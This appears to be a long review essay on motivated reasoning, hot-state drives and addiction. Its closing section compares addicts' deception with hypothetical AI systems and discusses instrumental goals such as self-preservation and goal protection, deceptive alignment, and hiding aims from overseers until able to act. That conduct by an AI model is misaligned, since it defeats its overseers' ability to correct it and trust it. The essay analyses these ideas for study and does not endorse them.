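Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether people also persuade themselves outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions. The organizers announce a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. They randomly assign teams to argue for or against it and give them 15 minutes to prepare without research. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four competitions, covering 19 motions. The debaters answered questions before the motions were announced, just before each debate, and after it.

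Random assignment makes it possible to tell what caused a difference in beliefs. A politician who argues for open borders probably believed in them beforehand, but a debater gets her side by a draw. The first survey confirmed that the two sides started with the same beliefs on average, so if they disagree about the facts after 15 minutes of preparation, the likely cause is the side they had to argue. Everyone also knows that the draw is random, whereas a participant in an ordinary experiment might suppose that the researcher gave her a position because it was the better one, which could change her mind without any motive to believe it.

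Some survey questions concerned facts that would help one side. For the motion on freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Just before the debates, the two sides' estimates differed by about 7 percentage points on average, with each side favoring the facts that helped its case. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side in favor would win most debates on the same motion in other rooms. The gap was about 6 points, which can't reflect confidence in their own speaking because their own debate didn't count. When debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, the two sides did not clearly differ before the debate and differed slightly after it.

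Schwardmann and colleagues rewarded accuracy to discourage insincere answers. If a debater reports a probability r that a statement is true, her chance of winning a prize is 1 − (1 − r)² if it is true and 1 − r² if it is false. Suppose she thinks the probability is 60%. If she says so, her chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 76%. Any other answer lowers that chance, so exaggerating to 67%, for example, reduces it to about 75.5%.

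In the two online competitions, the prize was 5 euros for some questions and 50 euros for others. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the gap in factual beliefs. The gap in confidence fell from about 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance.

This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it may appear. Even with the larger prize of 50 euros, exaggerating by 7 points would cost a debater only about 25 cents, or half a percentage point of the prize. Debaters' mistakes as a whole cost them more, about 2 euros compared with the debates' adjudicators, who had no side to argue. Still, most of the debaters had probably persuaded themselves. They had little reason to lie, since their answers didn't affect who won, and they don't seem to have been trying to please the researchers. Only 19% guessed roughly what the study was about, and leaving them out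 did not reduce the effect.

The effect was hard to get rid of. An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly reduce it, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. At the online competitions, about 80% of the post-debate gap in factual beliefs remained on the second day. This gap was smaller among more experienced debaters (about 4 points, compared with 10 among the less experienced), but they were just as biased about which side would win elsewhere. The bias persisted even though the adjudicators, who belong to the same debating community, expected it and even overestimated its effect on factual beliefs.

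In their 15 minutes, debaters came up with an average of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence. Debaters apparently don't correct for having looked mostly for arguments on one side.

Someone who had to list arguments for one side but didn't care who won might end up with much the same beliefs as the debaters, so the debating study doesn't settle whether a wish biases reasoning directly or only determines which question people ask themselves. The commission experiment is more informative here because it gave advisers a reason to prefer one investment without assigning them a case to argue.

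Laboratory effects have mostly been larger than those at the competitions. On average, the effects in the debating study were about 21% of the size of those in the seven earlier studies that Schwardmann and colleagues could compare them with. According to their summary, the order of information in *Bribing the Self* made a 34-percentage-point difference to advisers' beliefs about which investment the client would prefer. The sample was 900 online workers, who were not paid for accuracy on that question. In an experiment by Chen and Gesche (2017) with 99 participants, a commission for recommending an investment made advisers 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves, which lying to a client wouldn't explain.

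Some of the laboratory figures are probably too high. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 94 people bargained over a made-up lawsuit. Opponents who knew their roles before they read the case disagreed more about what would be fair than those who learned them afterwards. The difference was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations, but an exact replication in 2019 found about 0.65. Journals' preference for striking results could explain part of such declines. Bias also varies by question, and researchers may choose questions where it is likely to be large. At the debating competitions, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average for a motion about private military companies, and absent for several others.

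### Whether stronger reasoners are more biased

Being good at reasoning might help people see through excuses or make them. In 2017 Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this by giving 1,111 Americans a table of numbers that is easy to misread. Suppose that crime fell in 220 of 300 cities (73%) that banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and in 110 of 130 cities (85%) without a ban. Crime fell more often without the ban, but someone who looked only at the cities with a ban could conclude that it worked.

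When the table was supposedly about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to read it correctly. When it was about gun control, their success depended heavily on whether the right answer suited their politics, and this political gap was wider than among people who were not good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues called the effect *motivated numeracy* and proposed that people with strong reasoning abilities use them selectively, to protect beliefs they value.

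The stopping rule could explain this. Someone who glances at the table and sees the answer she wants has no reason to look again. If the answer is unwelcome, she does look again, but she finds any mistake only if she is good enough with numbers. Numerical ability would therefore help most when the first impression is both wrong and unwelcome.

The effect has not replicated well. Ballarini and Sloman reported failing to replicate it while testing a way of reducing bias. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their experiment was a convincing replication. That objection is harder to make against *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), which used a large sample and did not find that people who were better with numbers were more biased.

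A preregistered British study published in November 2025 points, if anything, in the opposite direction. Its 504 participants gave 4,963 ratings of news messages and showed motivated reasoning on both political and nonpolitical topics. Cognitive reflection, roughly the habit of checking one's first answer, probably had a small relation to motivated reasoning. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with less bias than with more. Results for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, were inconclusive.

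In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the conflicting results. They gave people in Austria, Germany and the UK a difficult news quiz on immigration, climate change, inequality and a fourth topic that combined science, public health and conspiracy theories. They also asked each participant about her own views. They measured motivated reasoning as the probability that a participant gets an item right when the truth suits her views, minus the probability that she gets it right when it doesn't.

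By this definition of bias, a person can become more accurate without becoming less biased. Suppose one participant is right 65% of the time when the truth is welcome and 50% of the time when it isn't, while a more able participant is right 75% and 60% of the time. The second participant is more accurate even when the truth is unwelcome, but the bias is 15 percentage points for both. Cefala and colleagues found roughly this pattern overall. Intelligence and education improved accuracy whether or not the truth was welcome, but did not clearly change the size of the bias.

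On the fourth topic, however, more educated people showed more motivated reasoning. In the quiz's second round, participants saw imperfect information about the right answers and could change their own. On the fourth topic, people who scored higher on an intelligence test were more selective about which new information they accepted.

Cefala and colleagues attribute this to how strongly people felt, since the abler participants held stronger opinions only on that topic. If that is right, the abler participants may have had a stronger motive to defend their opinions, rather than more skill at finding excuses. An experiment on ability therefore has to hold the strength of the motive constant.

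Motivated reasoning may also be stronger when questions are harder. It was considerably stronger in this quiz than in earlier studies with easier questions, and Cefala and colleagues suggest that complex subjects leave people more room to believe what they want. But the studies differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

### Paying people to be accurate

People lose nothing by giving answers they don't believe in an ordinary survey. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, studied how much this matters by asking Americans to predict inflation over the coming year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and 1,017 in March 2025, under a Republican one. About half of the first group took part again. Some participants received only fixed fees, while others could earn up to $10, paid a year later, if their predictions came close to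 the actual rate.

When participants were not paid for accuracy, predictions shifted when the presidency changed hands. The Democrats' average rose from 1.7% to 11.6%, while the Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, a prediction that prices would drop. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the two parties' distributions of predictions by about 70%, and the difference between their averages was no longer statistically significant.

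Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement was cheap talk. On this view, a Republican who predicted falling prices was mainly expressing support for the president, and stopped when doing so might cost her money. Her wish affected what she said much more than what she believed. The remaining gap, which they attribute to motivated belief, was concentrated among economic pessimists and people whose party was out of power.

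The 70% figure may overstate how much of the gap was insincere, because payment can also change how people think. Someone with money at stake may consider the question more carefully, or remember the price of groceries instead of the last speech she heard. In Kunda's terms, payment strengthens the accuracy goal. Payment can therefore reduce both insincere answers and real bias, and the size of the total reduction does not show how much came from each.

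Other experiments have found smaller reductions. Rholes and Wabitsch report that Peterson and Iyengar (2021) reduced partisan differences on politicized factual questions by about a third. In four experiments with a total of 3,364 Americans, payments of up to a dollar reduced partisan bias in judging news headlines by about 30%, mostly by making people more willing to believe true stories that favored the other party. The last experiment also tested an appeal to be accurate without payment, which increased belief in such stories by about 63% as much as payment did. People who only read the appeal had no financial reason to say what they thought a fact-checker wanted to hear, so payment probably works partly by making people more careful, not only by making them more honest.

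These results don't necessarily conflict with the debating study, where a tenfold increase in the prize made no clear difference. Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accurate answers about facts and about the other debates at every competition, so they were comparing a small prize with a large one. Even the small prize may have removed most of the answers that people gave without believing them. The 7-point gap is best compared with the disagreement that remained after Rholes and Wabitsch started paying.

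Unpaid answers are a poor measure of how much a wish has biased someone's beliefs, because a person can repeat her party's position for years without basing any of her decisions on it. A better measure is what she does when a mistake would hurt her, as when advisers choose investments for themselves.

### From biased belief to planning

The experiments provide good evidence that what people want can bias what they believe, and that a small commission can be enough to cause this. Hutmacher and colleagues note that similar biases appear even in simple, abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on a person's self-image, although nobody knows whether the same mechanism produces them. This makes it less likely that motivated reasoning always depends on defending an identity. The commission experiment doesn't settle the matter, because an adviser who persuades herself may be doing so to keep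 seeing herself as honest.

The effect is usually modest when experimenters pay participants for accuracy. Debaters shifted their estimates only a few points toward what suited them. But a small bias can still decide a close choice. For example, it can lead an adviser who is almost indifferent between two investments to recommend the one that pays her.

Very little of this evidence concerns whether a wish can recruit planning. In most of the experiments, participants could only answer questions, so a wish could influence only their answers. The people who kept staring at the test strip did act, but waiting a little longer is hardly a new means of getting what they wanted. No experiment placed an obstacle in the participants' way and tested whether they found a way around it.

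In the closest case, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, 2020), advisers chose when to learn about their commission. They could evaluate the investments first if they wanted to remain impartial, or learn about the commission first if they wanted to be free to persuade themselves. In experiments with 6,500 participants, including financial and legal professionals, over 40% of advisers preferred the order that makes self-persuasion easier, even when they had to give something up for it. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found that advisers anticipated how this order would affect them.

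The advisers did more than reach a biased conclusion, because they were arranging the conditions under which they would later judge. But Saccardo and Serra-Garcia had offered them both orders, so the advisers only had to pick one. To show that a wish had led advisers to plan, an experimenter would have to not mention the more convenient order and see whether any adviser thought to ask for it.

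## Laboratory experiments on strong drives and competing goals

The advisers and debaters in those experiments wanted a commission or a win, which are fairly weak motives compared with severe hunger, pain or drug craving. A stronger drive might bias beliefs more, or it might change what people want so much that their beliefs hardly matter.

### What a hot state does to choices

The economist George Loewenstein favored the second view. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) uses the term *visceral factors* for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, craving and strong emotions. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad) and changes how much a person wants some things compared with others. For example, hunger is unpleasant and makes food more attractive. Hunger also passes, whereas a taste for barbecued chicken tends to last.

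As a visceral factor such as hunger or craving grows stronger, it narrows a person's attention. Anything that doesn't relieve it loses value, so a cocaine addict on a binge may stop caring about food, sleep and family. People also give more weight to the present, so a hungry person may take a small meal now over a better one tomorrow, even if she will be just as hungry tomorrow. They also become more selfish, which is why interrogators deprive prisoners of sleep or water to make them betray their friends.

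The harm a drive does depends on its intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly leaves work early. At moderate levels, people struggle with themselves and may put the alarm clock across the room to make themselves get up. At the extreme, people hardly decide at all, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

Loewenstein also expresses the idea mathematically, writing the value of a meal as v(x, a, t), where x is the amount of food, a is how hungry the person is and t is how long she has to wait. In the simplest version, each visceral factor affects the value of only one kind of good. Hunger should therefore make people impatient for food but not for money, as long as they can't spend the money on food.

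The usual explanation of impatience doesn't include hunger. It assumes that people value a reward less if they can't have it immediately. Suppose someone multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each day of delay, and by a further 0.8 if it isn't available today. A week ahead, she prefers a reward of 12 on Tuesday to one of 10 on Monday, because 0.9 × 12 is 10.8 and the further 0.8 applies to both. On Monday the 0.8 applies only to the later reward, which is now worth 0.8 × 10.8, or 8.64, so she changes her mind and takes the 10.

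Loewenstein objects that this should happen with every kind of good, and that it can't explain why cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls. He cites a 1984 study of pregnant women, most of whom said they wanted to give birth without anesthesia. Most changed their minds once labor began, including women who had given birth before. None did so in the days before labor, although the delay was shrinking then too, which suggests that the pain changed their minds.

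On this account, people in a hot state often know that they are making a mistake. Someone with a phobia may know that the thing she fears is harmless and still be unable to go near it. Her fear outweighs her judgment without changing her belief or making her plan anything. This is a third effect a drive can have, besides distorting beliefs and recruiting the ability to plan.

### Temptation and the use of reasoning

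If a drive only outweighs judgment, a smoker with a craving should still conclude that waiting is better, but smoke anyway. *The Push and Pull of Temptation* (Nordgren and Chou, 2011) tested whether the drive changes that conclusion. In some earlier studies, temptation distorted people's thinking in favor of giving in, while in others it prompted self-control, as when a dieter sees a cake and immediately remembers the diet. Nordgren and Chou proposed that the outcome depends on whether the person is in a hot or a cold state.

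One of their experiments involved 53 smokers. Some smoked just before it began, and the rest had gone three hours without a cigarette. Everyone rated how pleasurable smoking is. Later, each in the same state as before, they rated it again, but this time they could either smoke right away and earn nothing or wait 40 minutes and earn 3 euros.

The smokers who had just had a cigarette were more willing to wait. When they faced the choice, they also rated smoking as less pleasurable than they had in their first rating, while the craving smokers rated it as more pleasurable.

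Another experiment measured attention by timing how long 49 male students in committed relationships looked at pictures of attractive women. Some of the men first watched an erotic film, and the others watched a filmed fashion show. A week later they repeated the procedure, but this time the experimenters described the women as incoming students, whom the men might actually meet. The men who had watched the erotic film looked for longer than they had the first time, while the others looked for less time.

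This is the closest laboratory evidence that one general ability can serve either side of a conflict. Nordgren and Chou compared each group with itself and found that the same temptation moved craving and satisfied smokers in opposite directions. A difference between the groups alone would show only that cigarettes appeal more to people who want one. People judge how enjoyable something would be in all kinds of decisions, and here that ability gave satisfied smokers a reason to wait and craving smokers a reason to smoke. In *Want To Resist Temptation?*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, Nordgren objects to the picture of reason as an angel on one shoulder and passion as a devil on the other, saying that in a hot state "you have the devil on both shoulders."

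The evidence doesn't quite establish that. The offer of an immediate cigarette may have intensified the craving, and a smoker with a stronger craving might sincerely expect more pleasure without doing any reasoning. This would fit Loewenstein's view that having something within reach can trigger an appetite for it. It doesn't explain why the satisfied smokers' ratings fell, but they may have decided to wait and then lowered their ratings to justify the decision, which would be rationalization. The samples were also small. Even on Nordgren and Chou's interpretation, the result shows distorted beliefs, not planning. Only 3 euros stood between the craving smokers and a cigarette, so they had no need for a plan.

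### Sexual arousal and the choice of means

In *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) asked directly about the means people would use. They lent laptops to 35 male students at Berkeley, who answered questions in private. In the aroused condition, the students masturbated while looking at erotic photographs, and the program accepted answers only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. Twenty-four of the students answered both aroused and unaroused, at least a day apart. Answers ranged from 0 (no) through 50 (possibly) to 100 (yes).

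| Question | Not aroused | Aroused |
|---|---|---|
| Take a date to a fancy restaurant to improve the chance of sex? | 55 | 70 |
| Tell a woman "I love you" for the same purpose? | 30 | 51 |
| Encourage a date to drink? | 46 | 63 |
| Keep trying after a date says no? | 20 | 45 |
| Slip a woman a drug? | 5 | 26 |
| Always use a condom with a new partner of unknown history? | 88 | 69 |
| Can a woman get pregnant if the man withdraws? | 92 | 92 |
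| Can a good friend transmit a disease? | 86 | 89 |

Arousal made the men more willing to use every means on the list and less willing to use a condom, but it did not change their knowledge of the risks. Ariely and Loewenstein conclude that arousal changes how people weigh benefits against drawbacks. Some beliefs did shift, however. The aroused men agreed more strongly that condoms reduce pleasure (78 versus 66) and spoil spontaneity (73 versus 58). This fits Kunda's view that wishes mostly affect questions with some room for interpretation, since how much of a nuisance a condom is leaves more room for interpretation than whether withdrawal prevents pregnancy.

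The results about means are alarming, but they don't show that arousal prompts planning. The researchers supplied the means, and the men only said how likely they would be to use them, just as the advisers were given the choice of when to learn about their commission. The men were also predicting their own behavior and may have been wrong. Arousal may just have made them more candid, but then the effect should have been larger for embarrassing questions, and it was about the same as for other questions.

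Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raised another possibility, that the aroused men were too busy to answer carefully because they had to manage the photographs, the arousal rating and the questions at once. On the questions where the researchers expected arousal to raise the answers, the average rose from 36 to 53, close to the 50 that random key-pressing would produce. But random answers would also have lowered the 92 for the pregnancy question, which didn't change.

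Imhoff and Schmidt ran two experiments, with 84 and 86 students, in which men and women listened to erotic or neutral stories. Arousal made both sexes say they were more likely to engage in uninhibited sexual behavior, but had no clear effect on other kinds of uninhibited behavior. This suggests that the drive acted narrowly rather than loosening self-control in general.

The support is only moderate. These results exclude 16 people in the first experiment and 19 in the second whose reported arousal didn't match the story they heard. With everyone included, the effect was weaker in the first experiment and no longer statistically significant in the second. One reason may be that the stories were a mild stimulus, raising average arousal to only 32 out of 100 in the first experiment. Imhoff and Schmidt left out the explicit date-rape questions, so they didn't retest the most worrying answers.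 *Love on the Brain*, a replication with 91 men and women that used explicit video clips, found a smaller effect than the original.

### Craving, hunger and impatience

A drive has a wider influence than Loewenstein's simplest formula allows if it makes people impatient for things that can't satisfy it. Giordano and colleagues (2002) compared how opioid-dependent patients valued delayed rewards when they were mildly deprived and when they were not. According to Bhatia and Loewenstein's *Drive States*, craving made the patients more impatient for both heroin and money.

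The effect on money has two possible explanations. Craving may make people more short-sighted in general, or the patients may have wanted money sooner because it buys heroin. The second would be simple reasoning about means to an end, which is much closer to planning.

Testing a reward that doesn't help satisfy the drive can separate these explanations. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, had 50 students choose between smaller, sooner and larger, later imaginary amounts of food, money and music downloads, once after eating and once after a ten-hour fast. Hunger increased impatience for food by about 1.7 standard deviations, and for both money and music by about 0.8. If the students had wanted money as a means to food, hunger should have increased their impatience for money more than for music, which can't buy food. The equal effects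 suggest that hunger, at least, makes people more impatient in general.

This may not happen reliably. A later review is titled *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*. De Ridder, Kroese and colleagues (2014), in *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, found that hungrier people were better at appreciating large future rewards and made more profitable choices in a gambling task where people learn from experience which options pay. The effect of hunger on food choices is much less controversial.

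In *The Hungry Lens*, March and Gluth (2024) used eye-tracking to study how hunger affects those choices. Seventy people chose between pairs of foods, once while hungry and once while sated. Each food appeared as a picture with a Nutri-Score, a label that grades how healthy the food is. The participants generally preferred the tastier food, but their odds of choosing it were about 19% lower when they were sated. They looked at the pictures more than the labels in both states, and the difference was greater when they were hungry.

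March and Gluth then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each food until one is far enough ahead, and gives less weight to whatever she isn't looking at. In the model, hunger increased the weight of taste relative to health and made people discount health information even more when they weren't looking at it. Hunger didn't increase the discounting of taste information in the same way. A hungry person who has seen that a snack is unhealthy may therefore act almost as if she hadn't.

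Once March and Gluth took gaze into account, the remaining effect of hunger on choice was no longer clear, which suggests that hunger works partly through attention. But people also look longer at whatever they are about to choose, so the decision may have caused some of the gaze. Settling this would require an experiment that controls where hungry people look. The finding does fit Byrnes's theory, in which desires influence thought mainly by directing attention, and it doesn't require anyone to have believed anything false about the food.

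### How pursuing one goal hides others

Pursuing any goal can make people lose sight of their other goals, even when they are neither hungry nor aroused, an effect called goal shielding. In the six studies of *Forgetting all else*, the strength of this effect depended on how committed people were to their current goal and on traits such as anxiety, depression and tenacity. The effect was stronger for other goals that served the same broader purpose as the current one, and weaker for those that would help with the current one.

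If this is right, shielding would suit a drive because it would remove competing goals and spare useful means. While the player is absorbed in her game, she should be especially unlikely to think of other ways to relax, such as a bath or a novel. She should more easily think of making coffee, which would help her stay awake.

Goschke and Dreisbach observed a similar effect as it happened. Forty students watched arrows appear left of, right of, above or below the center of a screen. Half had to report which way each arrow pointed and ignore where it was, and the other half did the reverse. All of them also had to remember a second task, such as pressing the space bar whenever an arrow appeared below the center. Only six of the 204 trials in each block contained such a cue.

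Sometimes an arrow's direction and position conflicted, as when an arrow at the bottom pointed left. Students missed more cues on these trials, and the increase was far larger when the cue depended on the feature they were trying to ignore. If they had missed cues only because these trials were harder, it shouldn't have mattered much which feature defined the cue. Goschke and Dreisbach conclude that conflict made the students protect their current task by shutting out distractions, including the cue they had agreed to watch for.

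The second intention still affected the students, however. Arrows that merely resembled the cue slowed them down, presumably because they had to check whether each one was the actual cue. A goal that is being shielded against can apparently keep interrupting a person, even as they become more likely to miss the moment to act on it.

In *Inhibition in goal systems*, McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008) offer a different explanation of why people stop thinking of alternatives. Recalling one item from memory tends to make related items harder to recall, whether or not this is useful. In two experiments, they found that repeatedly recalling one means to a goal inhibited competing means to the same goal. On this view, the player may forget her sister just because she keeps thinking about the next level, and not because forgetting protects the game.

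The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who care more about a goal probably also think about it more often. The memory account has more difficulty explaining the arrow results, where the effect changed from one trial to the next depending on whether there was a conflict, but it may well explain some of the slower effects. In *Whither Inhibition?*, Werner, Inzlicht and Ford (2022) go further and argue that psychologists should stop treating inhibition as a process, since after a century they don't agree on what it is. They would use the word only for a result that people try to achieve. On this view, a goal's failure to come to mind doesn't show that anything suppressed it.

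Another reason for caution is that researchers often activate a goal by *priming*, or exposing people to words or pictures associated with it, and some well-known priming effects have replicated poorly. Shanks and colleagues (2015) tested claims that romantic primes make men take more risks and spend more on luxuries. None of their eight studies found any effect, according to *Do Men Really Take More Risks And “Show Off”*, a Sex and Psychology blog post about the work.

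Defenders of the original findings replied that such effects depend on context, and that a statistical analysis of the published results suggested a real effect. In *Reply to Sundie et al*, Shanks's side answered that these arguments contradict each other. A priming effect unrelated to romance has also failed to replicate. A 2008 study had found that handling a hot pack made people more generous, but *Replication of “Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth”* reports no such effect among 861 participants.

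None of these experiments tested goal shielding, so they are only indirect evidence against it. But they make it risky to rely on any finding that depends on a subtle cue having activated a goal. Goschke and Dreisbach's result is safer in this respect, because they told the students openly what to do.

### Narrowed attention and planning

Narrowed attention could be mistaken for recruited planning, because both make a person pursue one thing to the exclusion of others. But planning also requires the person to think of something she isn't already doing, work out what it would lead to, and often put up with a delay. Hot states seem to make delay harder to tolerate, and there is some evidence about how they affect the ability to work out consequences.

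van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2021), in *Hunger improves reinforcement-driven but not planned action*, tested 32 people after a 14-hour fast and again after a full meal. On each turn they chose one of two rockets. Each rocket flew to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. There they picked one of two aliens, which might give them a penny.

Suppose a rocket flies to a planet it rarely visits, and the alien there gives a reward. Someone who just repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket next time, but someone who thinks ahead will switch to the other rocket because it is more likely to go to that planet.

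The researchers calculated a score for each strategy from how often people stayed with the same rocket:

repetition = (stay after usual trip, paid + stay after unusual trip, paid) − (stay after usual trip, unpaid + stay after unusual trip, unpaid)

planning = (stay after usual trip, paid + stay after unusual trip, unpaid) − (stay after usual trip, unpaid + stay after unusual trip, paid)

A person who stays 80% of the time after any payment and 50% of the time otherwise scores 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 for repetition and 1.3 − 1.3 = 0 for planning. Hunger raised the average repetition score by about 0.1 and left the planning score almost unchanged.

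Hunger therefore strengthened a simple habit of repeating choices that had been rewarded, without measurably changing how well people planned ahead. With only 32 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a small change in planning. The results suggest that hunger doesn't improve planning in general. But because choosing the right rockets earned money rather than food, hungry people might still direct the planning ability they have toward getting food.

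If McCulloch and colleagues are right, someone who keeps picturing the usual way to satisfy a drive will find it harder to think of other ways. A smoker who can think only of the corner shop, which is closed, may not think of asking the neighbor who smokes. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) similarly expect people who have settled on a goal to filter out information that seems irrelevant to it. This helps them pursue the goal, but Romeo may fail to notice a ladder if he is concentrating on the wall.

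However, competing goals restrict which means a person will consider. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit* (Kopetz, 2007) argues that people with several active goals concentrate on means that serve all of them, which leaves fewer means to any one goal. If so, shutting out the other goals should make more means available. For example, a player who has forgotten that she wants her colleagues' respect can consider calling in sick. The aroused students' answers fit this pattern, since the students became more willing to use means that their other values would normally rule out. Shutting out other goals in this way makes a person less scrupulous, but not necessarily more inventive.

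People may feel a need to plan for their goals even when they are not in a hot state. *Consider it done!* reports that unfulfilled goals occupy people's thoughts, and that committing to a specific plan can stop this. A person might therefore keep thinking about an unsatisfied drive until they have worked out how to satisfy it. But these experiments studied students' goals in general, and planning to buy cigarettes tomorrow may do very little to relieve a smoker's craving tonight.

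A strong drive may thus make a person pursue its object harder but plan for it less well. These effects need not occur at the same time. Ariely and Loewenstein mention heroin addicts who valued an extra dose, to be received a week later, about twice as highly just before their daily maintenance dose as just after it. Someone who makes a commitment while craving can carry it out later with a clear head. A person who gets hold of a drug day after day alternates between craving and a clear head many times, and an hour-long experiment captures at most one of these changes.

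## Clinical observation of addiction

Addiction is probably the clearest human case in which a narrow drive seems to direct a person's planning. Someone addicted to heroin has to obtain it almost every day, often for years, and each time needs money, a supplier and a place to use it. Doctors and relatives who watch this for months see behavior that an hour in a laboratory can't reveal, such as what the person does when a source of money runs out.

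In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety, Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe a young man they call Dave, who began using drugs, mostly heroin, at 14, after his parents divorced. Fights about the drugs left him homeless. He keeps coming back to his family in tears, asking to sleep on the couch for a few nights. Each time, they believe he has changed and take him in, and a few days later he disappears with all the money and valuables he can carry. Mir-Montazeri, who has met many such patients as a doctor on a psychiatric ward, learned to pay less attention to their appeals and more to what they did.

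Dave's visits look planned. He has to know what will move his parents, how long they will stay on guard and where they keep their money, all of which he learned for other reasons while growing up with them. But he may simply have repeated a first visit that happened to work. If he persuades his grandmother to plead for him after his parents change the locks, that would be better evidence of planning, because habit alone would only lead him to ring the bell again.

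Dave may even be sincere every time. Loewenstein argues that people who aren't craving a drug underestimate how strongly a later craving will affect them. His example is former users who think they can safely take a little and soon return to their old pattern. Dave might mean everything he says on the doorstep, then take the money three days later during a craving he hadn't expected. His parents would lose the same amount either way, but his tears would be a deception only if he had already planned the theft.

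Case reports like this are good evidence that the pattern occurs. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner combined several patients into Dave to protect confidentiality, so his story doesn't show that any one person did all of these things. Such reports also don't show how common the behavior is, because psychiatric wards mostly treat people whose addiction has gone badly, not people who gave up heroin at 25 without help.

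Case reports can't settle the mechanism either. *A Visceral Account of Addiction* (1999), a later chapter by Loewenstein, lists several rival theories. The disease theory likens addiction to an infection. Becker and Murphy treat it as a rational choice in which using a drug now changes how much a person will enjoy it later, as when someone listens to classical music to acquire a taste for it. Herrnstein and Prelec compare it to bad habits such as workaholism, which develop when people don't notice a gradual decline. Loewenstein emphasizes craving most. A doctor who saw Dave leave with the family silver couldn't tell from that which theory was right.

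### The comparison with deceptive AI

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare patients like Dave with hypothetical AI systems that pursue a single goal whatever the consequences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that certain intermediate goals would help an agent reach almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals from changing, improving one's own intelligence, finding better technology, and acquiring resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of these in people with addictions: protecting their final goals, finding better technology, and acquiring resources.

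Acquiring resources is the clearest example, since Dave needs money to buy heroin. Better technology might include learning to inject the drug instead of smoking it, which makes a small amount go further. The evidence for goal protection is much weaker. It comes from drug cultures, which set themselves apart from the rest of society and so make it harder for their members to quit. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner admit that individual users probably don't intend this. A woman whose friends all play chess would also find it hard to give up chess, but that doesn't mean she chose her friends to protect her interest in it.

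Addicts have not been found to try to improve their own intelligence, presumably because money is easier to get. They do pursue resources and technology, but this is weaker evidence for the comparison because other people pursue them too. The comparison depends more on the claim that addiction makes people extremely single-minded, so that they lose interest in food, sex and their old friends.

Lying can be explained without such a strong claim. A person with an addiction needs shelter, money or a prescription from people who want her to stop using the drug. They won't help if they think she will keep using, so she has a reason to convince them that she wants what they want. Once she has what she needs, she goes back to the drug. Common tactics include empty promises, playing the victim, making others feel guilty and threatening self-harm. According to Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner, addicts seem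 to lie only when they can gain by it, which suggests that they lie as a means to an end and not because they are generally dishonest.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner point out that people manage one another's beliefs all the time, and addiction adds a goal that family and doctors oppose. A drive may therefore quite easily lead anyone with ordinary social skills to deceive people when she needs their help and they would refuse it if they knew her aim.

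Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner do not go as far as saying that addicts show deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its goals. They see no comparable immediate threat to an addict's goals and no clear equivalent of the end of training. This may concede too much, because an addict can scheme by hiding her aim from overseers until she can act on it. For example, a patient on a locked ward might tell the staff that her cravings have gone so that they will discharge her and she can buy heroin.

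They also note two limits to the comparison. Addiction tends to reduce people's cognitive abilities, which restricts the harm they can do, but AI systems have no such restriction by default. Addicts also remain human, with familiar motives and a shared culture, so other people can usually guess what they are trying to do. An AI system might misunderstand an instruction disastrously without meaning to deceive anyone, and experience with people like Dave would not help predict that.

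### Relapse by small steps

People who have given up a drug often start again without apparently meaning to. Loewenstein's *Out of Control* opens with an account by the addiction researcher Avram Goldstein, who held that a decision to use the drug always comes before a relapse, "however vague and inchoate" it may be. He saw this decision as impulsive and provoked by craving. He describes Charlie T, a former heroin addict whose urine test showed that he had suddenly used the drug after a long break. Charlie had felt an irresistible craving and rushed out of the house to find heroin, knowing even then that it was a disastrous thing to do.

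Loewenstein suspects that Goldstein calls this a decision to hold drug users responsible for it, and thinks the word hardly fits. Charlie's craving hadn't distorted his beliefs, since he knew he was making a mistake. His planning, if he did any, went no further than finding heroin that day.

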